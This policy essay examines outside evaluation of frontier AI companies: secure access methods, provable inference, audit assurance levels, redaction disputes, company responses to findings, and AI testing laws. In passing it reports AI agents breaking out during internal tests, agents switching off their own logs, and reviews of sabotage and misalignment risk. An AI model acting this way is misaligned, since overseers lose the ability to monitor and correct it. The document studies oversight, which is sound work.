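The simplest protection is to choose evaluators carefully and limit what each one can see. A company can check their backgrounds, have them sign confidentiality agreements, give them accounts that expire automatically, and record every file they open. It can also divide the work, so that the person testing a model without its safeguards never sees the training records. Banks and drug companies already admit outside inspectors under rules like these, so AI companies don't have to wait for new technology. The rules deter careless and opportunistic people, but a contract may not stop someone determined enough to break the law.

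Having evaluators work on company equipment in company offices, as METR's six staff at Anthropic do, protects against theft by outsiders. In March, an attacker found a METR key on a personal cloud server, which can't happen to a key that never leaves the company's network. The company can also cap how fast data leaves that network. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy one terabyte of model weights, which gives the security team time to notice.

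In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) considered on-site work the safest arrangement but called it "currently unfeasible" because no international body could send inspectors into other countries' AI companies. That obstacle applies to compulsory cross-border inspections, and they recommended voluntary visits in the meantime. On-site work also lets the company watch the evaluators. If it sees their unpublished test questions, it could train its next model to answer them correctly.

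Testing a model on company premises does not stop it from breaking out by itself, as OpenAI's agents did during internal tests. METR (2026) said in August that a first scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking anyone. Whoever hosts a test still has to isolate and monitor it.

Evaluators can work remotely through a controlled interface that runs their experiments on the company's servers and returns only the results. They can measure what happens inside the model, or even retrain it, without holding a copy. Academic projects such as the National Deep Inference Fabric already offer this kind of access for models with public weights.

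Even with secure access, the results an evaluator receives can still reveal information about the model's design. Before a model picks its next word, it turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every word in its vocabulary. If the list has 2,000 numbers, at most 2,000 of the sets of scores an evaluator collects can be mathematically independent, and the rest will be combinations of those. Counting the independent sets therefore reveals the length of the list, which companies usually keep secret. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this idea to recover the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. A company can reduce this risk by limiting how many scores it returns and watching for suspicious patterns of queries. Such a leak exposes trade secrets but gives little help to someone planning an attack.

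A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is a sealed part of a computer chip that runs programs hidden even from the machine's owner. It could keep the model's weights hidden from the evaluator and the test questions hidden from the company. Tlaie and Farrell thought this the most promising way to protect private data, but it was unclear in March 2025 whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. Charnock and colleagues add that everyone involved must be online at the same time. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting it, would offer stronger protection, but Tlaie and Farrell considered it far from ready for modern language models.

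*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests another technique for the most sensitive records, in which an AI system reads them and gives the auditor a summary or analysis. The auditor would never see a training recipe, and so could not remember it. But if the company being audited supplies the AI system, the auditor has to trust that the system's account of the company is accurate.

### Proving which model answered

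These methods mostly protect the company. The evaluator also needs protection, because the company could supply a well-behaved model for testing and sell customers a different one. Someone working inside the company can check for this by comparing hashes, which are short codes that change if even one number in a file changes. An outsider who sees only the model's answers can't make that comparison.

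Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a prototype called FlashProve that would let outsiders check too. The company first publishes a commitment, which works as a fingerprint of one exact set of weights. For each answer, the company can produce a proof that those weights generated it. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer, and the proof reveals nothing about the weights.

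In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best methods of this kind as thousands of times slower than running the model. FlashProve is much faster, but Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that a proof still takes about 72 times as much computing as the answer, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. That is too much to do for every answer, but if a company proved one answer in every thousand, chosen at random by someone else, the computing it needs would rise by only about 7% to 9%.

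It would also be practical for an evaluator. One high-end chip can produce proofs for about 110 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, so proving 1,000 answers of the maximum length would take about 2.6 hours, and checking them would take another 4.7 hours.

FlashProve's main problem is its maximum length. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives the limit as 1,024 tokens, or perhaps 750 words for the question and answer together. That is enough for a quiz question about biology but far too short for testing an AI agent that works for hours. Anthropic also tested FlashProve on one of Meta's downloadable models rather than on Claude, and warns that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code might not match exactly. Even a perfect version would prove only which model gave an answer, not that the model is safe, and it couldn't stop an evaluator from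 leaking the answer.

### What an auditor could conclude

The four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* describe how much confidence a reader should have in an auditor's conclusions, while Charnock and colleagues rate the access the auditor is given. For example, if a company claimed that its monitoring catches nearly every attempt by its AI agents to switch off their own logs, the assurance level would describe how confident a reader should be in the auditor's conclusion about that claim.

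At AAL-1, which the paper calls the peak of current practice, the auditor examines a particular system and relies heavily on what the company provides. If the company supplied the right agents and records, the auditor could conclude that the monitoring worked on them. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the whole organization. That auditor could interview the staff who handle alerts, look for agents that the monitoring doesn't cover, and say whether the claim holds across the company.

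An AAL-3 auditor would take even less for granted, and an AAL-4 auditor could rule out serious deception, such as a company hiding a second group of agents. The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet technically or organizationally feasible. Proofs like FlashProve's could eventually help with them, but an auditor would also have to know that the company had disclosed all its models and computers.

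METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic is probably closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, because METR interviewed staff and studied the company's research as a whole. But it worked largely from data that Anthropic supplied, so it couldn't have ruled out a determined attempt to mislead it. The assessment also took little staff time for a company of Anthropic's size. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's own effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. If each of the roughly fifteen interviews lasted two hours, they took 30 hours of Anthropic employees' time. Preparing the data and reviewing the report for secrets would have taken longer.

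### Which companies have accepted

Anthropic has accepted the most access. According to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, its embedded evaluators will also track figures such as how much of its research is done by AI and how it divides its computing power. These are among the facts a competitor would most like to know.

OpenAI has accepted secure access for chosen projects. Under the November agreements, assessors can get unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each project needs. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research will have a team of six inside the company for four months. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and will set its own priorities within that run. An evaluator limited to one run can't follow a problem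 into another, but it can study that run in more depth than any black-box test allows.

A third assessor, Goodfire, will analyze the internal workings of OpenAI's models, which goes beyond anything Charnock and colleagues had found in January. But Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The arrangement is better evidence that OpenAI can safely give outsiders access to its models than that it accepts independent judgment of them.

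Google and Meta aren't known to have accepted anything beyond METR's early 2026 pilot, and SpaceXAI isn't known to have opened its internal systems. But none of the three is publicly known to have turned down a specific offer of secure access, so we can't yet apply the test to them with much confidence. For DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models anyone can download, the test matters only for training records and unreleased systems.

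Anthropic and OpenAI rely mostly on protections that were already available in 2023, such as confidentiality agreements, company laptops and desks in the office. That year, METR tested GPT-4 with too little access for a proper evaluation. The newer methods, enclaves and cryptographic proofs, play no publicly known part in the autumn agreements. So a lack of secure methods doesn't explain why companies waited until 2026 to allow this much access.

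Fear may not explain why companies withheld deep access in 2023. Models were less dangerous then and evaluators had less experience, so companies may have thought deep access wasn't worth the trouble. But a company that now says it would admit evaluators if it could do so securely has to explain why its competitors' arrangements wouldn't work for it.

### The insider risk that remains

Under every arrangement described here, at least one person could still betray the company. Tlaie and Farrell include a rogue contractor among the threats to remote evaluations, and note that such a person needs strong motivation but few resources. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, a company might argue that even a very small chance of betrayal is too high.

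This argument includes the danger of admitting evaluators but omits the danger of keeping them out. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a catastrophic flaw that the company's own staff have missed, and outside evaluators would catch one in five such flaws in time. Admitting them would lower the chance of a catastrophe from such a flaw by one percentage point. If a leak would do as much damage as the flaw, however great that damage is, the company should admit them as long as they raise the chance of a leak by less than one percentage point.

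In the earlier illustration, where 100 employees could use a dangerous model, adding 30 equally careful testers raised the yearly chance of a leak by 2.7 percentage points. Thirty testers are too many by this standard. Three would raise the chance by less than 0.3 points, so the company should admit a small team.

The argument is stronger where a leak would do more harm than the flaw being tested for. In biological weapons testing, the leak of a model with its safeguards off could itself be catastrophic, so a company might reasonably leave that work to a few people with government security clearances. The argument is much weaker for evaluators who want to know whether a model deceives its developers or whether the company's monitoring works, because they can do most of that work with logs, training records and a model that still refuses to discuss pathogens.

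## Who controls publication, and what companies do with the findings

A company that has let an evaluator in has already taken the risk that they will steal a secret or misuse a model. Cutting a passage from the evaluator's report changes what readers learn but doesn't reduce that risk, because the evaluator has already seen the evidence. Cuts can therefore reveal more about a company's motives than a refusal of access, which could be a response to almost any danger of letting someone in.

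A company that removes training figures is probably thinking of competitors, but one that removes the fact that staff ignored safety alerts is more likely to be thinking of customers, regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers.

Readers can't see the missing passages, but an evaluator could count them without revealing their contents. Suppose a draft has 20 passages based on non-public information, ten favorable to the company and ten unfavorable, and the company removes six. If it chose them for their technical detail, and both groups were equally technical, the chance that all six would be unfavorable is about one in 185. Six unfavorable cuts would therefore be strong evidence that the company was hiding bad news. Four would mean little, because at least four of the six would be unfavorable by chance 31% of the time.

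Such a count could still mislead, because a failed safeguard may take more technical detail to describe than a successful one. It would also leave out anything the evaluator omitted before the company saw the draft.

### How METR's terms have changed

In 2023, METR's non-disclosure agreements with AI companies covered everything it learned. Later contracts gave it more freedom to publish, though some required the company to review and approve the text first. METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 left out reasoning extracts that might have helped someone copy the model. According to Sato, it also left out details of an "assurance checklist" and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. It is harder to see how a competitor could have used these.

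In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model acting on its own would contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could compare what the public would see with what Anthropic was withholding.

In the early 2026 pilot, companies could redact their own information or withdraw silently, but they couldn't block the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor changes in response to their comments. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so readers weren't told that some interesting supporting details had been removed.

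METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the four companies, which probably made it easier to get them all to take part. But customers who can't tell which company did better have no reason to reward it, so companies with good results have less reason to publish them.

Anthropic had a veto over METR's October 20, 2026 review but redacted nothing. Formally, METR had less freedom in this review than in the pilot.

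Anthropic had no such veto over the two documents METR published on November 5, but it could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what it removed.

| METR's work | What companies could control | What METR could tell readers about cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | Everything METR learned | Nothing without permission |
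| Four-company pilot, early 2026 | Their own non-public information, and whether to withdraw silently | METR noted only the cuts it thought highly relevant |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 20, 2026 | Anthropic could veto the review | Anthropic made no cuts |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research, November 5, 2026 | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made cuts, and whether findings depended on them |

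A company with the right to redact non-public information can remove almost all the evidence for an embedded evaluator's conclusions, because nearly everything the evaluator learns is non-public. The company can't change the conclusions themselves, and the evaluator at least has the right to tell readers that evidence was removed.

### The dispute over editorial control

A few days after Dario Amodei's September pledge to let evaluators publish without editorial control, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". On September 18, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluators that includes METR, responded with a letter setting out its conditions. Dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

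The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that the signatories wanted evaluators to be free to publish their results without retaliation from companies. They also wanted evaluators to have the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as a company's own risk assessors, and to be able to take concerns to its board. They wanted each company to admit several evaluators with different specialties and points of view.

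The Forum's members stood to gain from these terms, since some hoped to do the work, but the terms do address weaknesses in the earlier arrangements. An evaluator that can publish freely may still hold back if the company can end its access for doing so, and the protection from retaliation is meant to prevent this. Having several evaluators would also make it harder for a company to replace a critical one with a friendlier one unnoticed.

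The companies were less generous in private than in public. Reuters' two sources said that in the autumn negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies still wanted strict control on October 5 or later. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

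Anthropic replied that this account didn't fit all its work with evaluators. Those it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish. With new firms, however, Anthropic keeps the right to review and approve reports while the firms learn how its models work.

Anthropic has some reason to check a newcomer's report, because inexperienced testers make mistakes, and a false alarm about a frontier model could spread quickly. But it doesn't need a right of approval to correct mistakes. In the pilot, METR gave companies a week to comment and kept the final decision for itself. A company that disagreed with a finding could also publish a reply. Requiring approval gives Anthropic the most power over new firms, which are the least able to argue with it because they need a big client more than METR does.

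OpenAI told Reuters that it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. These terms are close to those METR accepted from Anthropic in November, though when evaluators can disclose cuts depends on who decides what counts as "large".

Stan also describes a contract that Reuters saw. It states that the companies already using the contract let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. If that description is right, some developers have accepted more generous terms than Anthropic gave METR.

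### Criticism that Anthropic let through

Anthropic has let METR publish some severe criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate. Part of the argument relied on a survey of staff who used the model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

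METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. Its own tests suggested the model couldn't do the research, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any important field.

METR expected Anthropic to revise its report in response, so it published one review of the original and another of the expected revision. It recommended that people read the review of the original. If METR had reviewed only the revision, its review could have been milder, and readers might not have realized how weak the original argument was. METR had done much the same in March, when it published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

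The review of October 20 was at least as critical. METR's best guess was that catastrophic risk from misaligned Anthropic models had been low in July, mainly because the models had limited abilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed this review and did not, which is hard to explain if its main aim was to avoid embarrassment.

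But vetoing the report would also have embarrassed Anthropic, which had announced five days earlier that METR's team was working inside the company and would publish its risk assessments. A blocked report would probably have drawn more attention than a critical one.

Anthropic had also left some examples out of the public version of its own risk report. After seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples were unfavorable to Anthropic, but they might also have helped someone evade the monitoring, which would be a good reason to withhold them. METR found a reasonable compromise by telling readers that the examples made the monitoring look worse, without describing them.

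### The assessment of November 5

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is the best test so far of what a company removes after giving an evaluator deep access. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR learned when models became available to most employees, so it could measure progress inside the company without waiting for public releases.

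AP (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's narrower claim applied to well-specified tasks whose results are easy to grade. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true speed-up was as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, this score has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The real uncertainty is larger, because the interval accounts for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the choice of models.

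Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, a much larger speedup than any of these figures. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but the estimate could be right even if whole projects sped up far less. If a project spent 55% of its time on work that AI speeds up 12-fold and 45% on things it can't speed up, such as waiting for a training run, it would take about half as long as before. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would go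 only about 2.2 times as fast.

Whether Anthropic's research will keep accelerating depends heavily on its bottlenecks. METR found none that would clearly prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get the report at all.

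METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what kinds of evidence are missing. They still have to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it. Cotra warned about a similar problem in September, arguing that nobody can develop safety standards based on opaque judgment. Cotra was worried mostly about companies' judgment, but it is also hard to base a standard on an independent expert's opinion if other experts can't check it.

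### What Anthropic told the public and what it told METR

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. In the private version, it put its central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible, but said the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

METR, which had calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This seems right, because a reader of the public version could easily have thought that Anthropic was comfortably below two. The plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, so the 1.5% difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to matter.

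The public wording made the acceleration look less dramatic while Anthropic's safety policy tied the company's obligations to how much AI was speeding up its progress. Protecting secrets doesn't explain this wording well, because Anthropic had already said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, and a competitor would have learned little more from the words "plausibly more than two".

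But Anthropic also left out its view that the central estimate was probably too high, and including that would have made the company look better. Since it omitted both favorable and unfavorable information, it may simply have shortened a complicated passage badly. Readers know about the private wording because METR disclosed it. Anthropic could have redacted this non-public information from METR's work and apparently chose not to, even though the disclosure made the company's public statement look incomplete.

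### Misuse, competition or embarrassment

Misuse risk explains the November redactions poorly. In October, Anthropic gave two reasons for keeping safety information private, misuse and commercial sensitivity, but it cited only commercial sensitivity when explaining the redactions to METR's assessment. Someone planning a cyberattack would gain very little from an analysis of Anthropic's research bottlenecks.

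Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, argued on X after the assessment appeared that the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster. In his argument, a competitor should buy more chips if it learns that Anthropic's researchers spend most of their time waiting for training runs, or hire more good researchers if it learns that they spend most of it deciding what to try next. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made its work harder to check.

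The cuts also fit a concern about competitors better than a fear of embarrassment. Anthropic removed evidence but left the conclusions, even the awkward ones. Its chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down, and AP's headline contrasted the company's acceleration with those calls. METR also said in its accompanying review that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold by July. A company that mainly feared bad publicity would have tried hardest to remove these findings.

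The missing evidence might not have embarrassed Anthropic. Mowshowitz infers that it supports the case for rapid acceleration more strongly than the published evidence does. That might alarm regulators, but the report came out two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, and many investors would have welcomed proof that the company was pulling ahead. The cuts are better evidence of secrecy because Anthropic withheld material that could have helped it sell shares.

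However, the same redaction can protect a company from both competitors and regulators. If the redacted analysis shows that research could soon accelerate much further, publishing it might help a rival and also lead to calls for a forced slowdown. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these possibilities worried Anthropic. It would help if Anthropic set a date for publishing the redacted material. Details of how a company trained its models in 2026 should be much less useful to competitors after a few years, so if competition is the main concern, Anthropic should be able to agree to delayed publication.

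### A request from the British Parliament

The British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade has since given Anthropic a chance to show that competition really is its main concern. On November 27, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked the company to provide either the full text of METR's assessment or an explanation of each redaction by December 4 (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*).

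Anthropic provided neither. White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, wrote in the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White said Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". White described this as a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

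Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne accepted there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said this didn't prevent Anthropic from showing it privately to a committee. Byrne also thought Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

A confidential copy would remove most of the danger from competitors, but Anthropic would still face politicians' reactions to the evidence. Agreeing to provide one would therefore support its explanation. Refusing would make it more likely that Anthropic feared political consequences, but wouldn't settle the matter, because committees sometimes leak. Parliamentary privilege also protects members from being sued for what they say in the House, so Anthropic would have little remedy if one of them revealed a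 secret there. It could reduce this risk by letting a few members read the report in a secure room without taking copies. If it rejected that too, its explanation would be much harder to believe.

### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on November 18, 2026, is the largest study of what companies do with outside findings. It draws 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models from 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

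Most of the findings didn't call for a company to do anything. The researchers classified 211 as adverse, meaning they rested on evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response to each of the 179 findings, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 findings (86.0%).

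Companies may have fixed some of the 86% of serious problems that had no documented response. If an evaluator reports a jailbreak and the company blocks it the next day without saying so, the study counts that as no response. It also counts a fix as no response if the company announces it without crediting the evaluator. The figure therefore depends on both how often companies fix problems and how often they document the fixes. The table shows combinations of these two rates that would produce the study's 14% documented response rate.

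| Share of significant findings the company fixed | Share of those fixes it documented and credited |
|---|---|
| 14% | 100% |
| 30% | 47% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 100% | 14% |

The case in the last row is very unlikely, because some flaws have no known fix and a company can't repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The case in the first row is also unlikely, because a company may fix a problem quietly to avoid helping attackers or plaintiffs' lawyers, or may have already found the flaw itself and seen no reason to mention anyone else.

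The study's definition also leaves out some useful responses. When METR criticized Anthropic's survey in May, it expected the company to revise its report. A more honest report is an improvement, but the definition doesn't count it because it isn't a change to the model, a safeguard or an access restriction.

The researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to outside findings in a way that others can attribute and verify. This is still a serious criticism, because an outsider, such as a hospital choosing a chatbot, can't tell whether a company fixed a problem quietly or never fixed it, and would have to treat both cases the same.

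The study also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but binding action followed in only one case. Companies have therefore had little reason so far to fear that an evaluator's report would lead regulators to punish them. If fear of consequences explains their restrictions, it is more likely to be fear of lawsuits, bad press or future regulation.

The researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes, like those in other industries. In the United States, for example, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates transportation accidents and recommends changes, but can't order them. The Department of Transportation has 90 days to say whether it will adopt a recommendation from the board, and must give reasons if it refuses.

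AI companies could accept a similar duty in their contracts with evaluators. A company could report that it had fixed a flaw without publishing how, and let the evaluator confirm that the fix worked. Competitors and criminals would learn very little from this, so neither trade secrets nor misuse risk would be a good reason to refuse.

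## What happens when the law requires or protects outside testing

Unlike a contract, which binds one company, a law can require every developer to admit outside evaluators or protect the developers that admit them. Legal protection should persuade companies that mainly fear lawsuits to accept testing, and a requirement that also applies to their rivals should persuade those that mainly fear competitors. Neither should matter much to companies that mainly fear misuse.

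Few if any AI laws yet prevent a company's own test results from being used against it, so the best evidence about the fear of lawsuits comes from environmental law. For the other motives, we can look at what AI companies have lobbied for.

### What the European Union asks for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models (2025) is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission can fine companies that break the Act up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

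Before releasing a model that could cause large-scale harm, a signatory must get qualified outsiders to evaluate it. The evaluators need experience with the risk in question and good information security, and they must agree to protect confidential information. A company can skip this step if the model is no riskier than one that has already gone through the process, or if it looked for evaluators early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. Because there are so few evaluators in the field, the second exemption could apply often.

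After release, the company must give some outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't sue them or close their accounts over their findings if they follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 working days. These terms are stronger than the voluntary safe harbors that companies offer, though the company still sets the criteria for choosing evaluators.

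The Code's weakness is that "appropriate" access can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to their own three levels of access, so a company that gives only black-box access could argue that it follows best practice.

Most of the large American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Google said it was still worried about requirements that might expose trade secrets. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Its objection covered the whole Code, so it is weak evidence of Meta's view of evaluators.

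### What American law asks for

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are transparency laws. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but a company can comply by saying it used none. The law also lets companies redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, if they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which adds third-party audits of whether companies follow their own safety policies, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. A company could make such an audit easier to pass by promising less in its policies.

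| Measure | Status | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not required, but companies must disclose how far they used it |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed in May 2026 | Yearly audit of whether a company follows its safety policy |
| Massachusetts proposal | In negotiation in September 2026 | Outside tests of the models every four months |
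| FRONTIER Act, US House | Introduced in July 2026 | Audits by licensed evaluators, every six months in the June draft |
| White House framework | Completed by August 2026 | Voluntary government reviews on unpublished terms |

The FRONTIER Act began as a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft applied to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In exchange, it would have overridden some state AI laws. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

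The Senate made less progress. A draft Senate bill would give AI companies a duty of care (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Bipartisan talks had stalled by September 29 (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection also blocked an AI safety bill that Senator Mark Warner was promoting (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

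The White House framework came from an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only a select group of companies would know the details. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, accepts that some test details could help attackers. But it sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one, and thinks a secret process can't build public trust. The secrecy also makes the framework poor evidence about companies' motives, because outsiders don't know what participating companies have agreed to.

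### What the companies lobbied for

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits from 2026. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. After the bill was amended, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill had many other provisions, so a company could have opposed it without objecting to outside audits.

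Two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the yearly audits in Illinois, although technology trade groups opposed them. According to Transformer, the endorsements suggest that the companies didn't expect compliance to be burdensome.

Anthropic supported a Massachusetts proposal for independent tests every four months, while Google and OpenAI opposed it, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Information. In August, OpenAI wrote to the legislators negotiating the bill, arguing that Massachusetts should copy Illinois instead.

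Fear of competitors doesn't explain this opposition well, because the proposal would have bound all large developers, including Anthropic. The burden may be a better explanation. If each evaluation lasted 20 working days, the minimum that Charnock and colleagues propose, three a year would take up 60 of about 250 working days. Companies also dislike following different rules in each state. But the Massachusetts proposal called for evaluators to test the models themselves, which is more likely to reveal unexpected problems than checking whether a company kept its promises. OpenAI's preference for Illinois is therefore also consistent with fear of what evaluators would find.

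OpenAI has also called for third-party audits in its blueprint for a federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the blueprint's main requirements, including the audits, rely on methods that don't exist yet. Until they do, a company gives up little by endorsing the audits.

The lobbying over the White House framework is the clearest support for the competition explanation. In July 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were quietly pressing for government reviews to cover rivals such as Meta and SpaceXAI. Some of the rivals wanted the government to concentrate on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which were the most capable. Both positions make commercial sense, since a review that delays a launch hurts a company less if its competitors have to wait too. But companies would worry about losing time even if reviewers never saw a trade secret.

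Companies have been more willing to give access to government testers than to independent ones. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US government's CAISI test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release (Desmarais, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government AI testing programme*). JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* adds that the testers may get versions with reduced or no safeguards. METR, an independent evaluator, lists no evaluation of an individual Google or xAI model.

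A company afraid of any of the three dangers could prefer to have the government test its models. Officials can vet their staff, federal employees who leak trade secrets can go to prison, and the public may never see the results. Refusing the government is also riskier than refusing a nonprofit. Still, the agreements show that Google and xAI will let some outsiders test unreleased models, so neither can easily argue that such testing is always too dangerous.

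### Anthropic's proposals

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei called for rules modeled on those for aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model's release if the results showed an unacceptable risk. The testers could be a government agency or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. Amodei also wanted protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

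A company determined to keep outsiders away probably wouldn't propose this. But the wording of a bill is better evidence of what a company would accept than an essay is, because a company risks little by publishing a proposal that Congress is unlikely to act on.

On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess companies and their models. Companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of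 killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.

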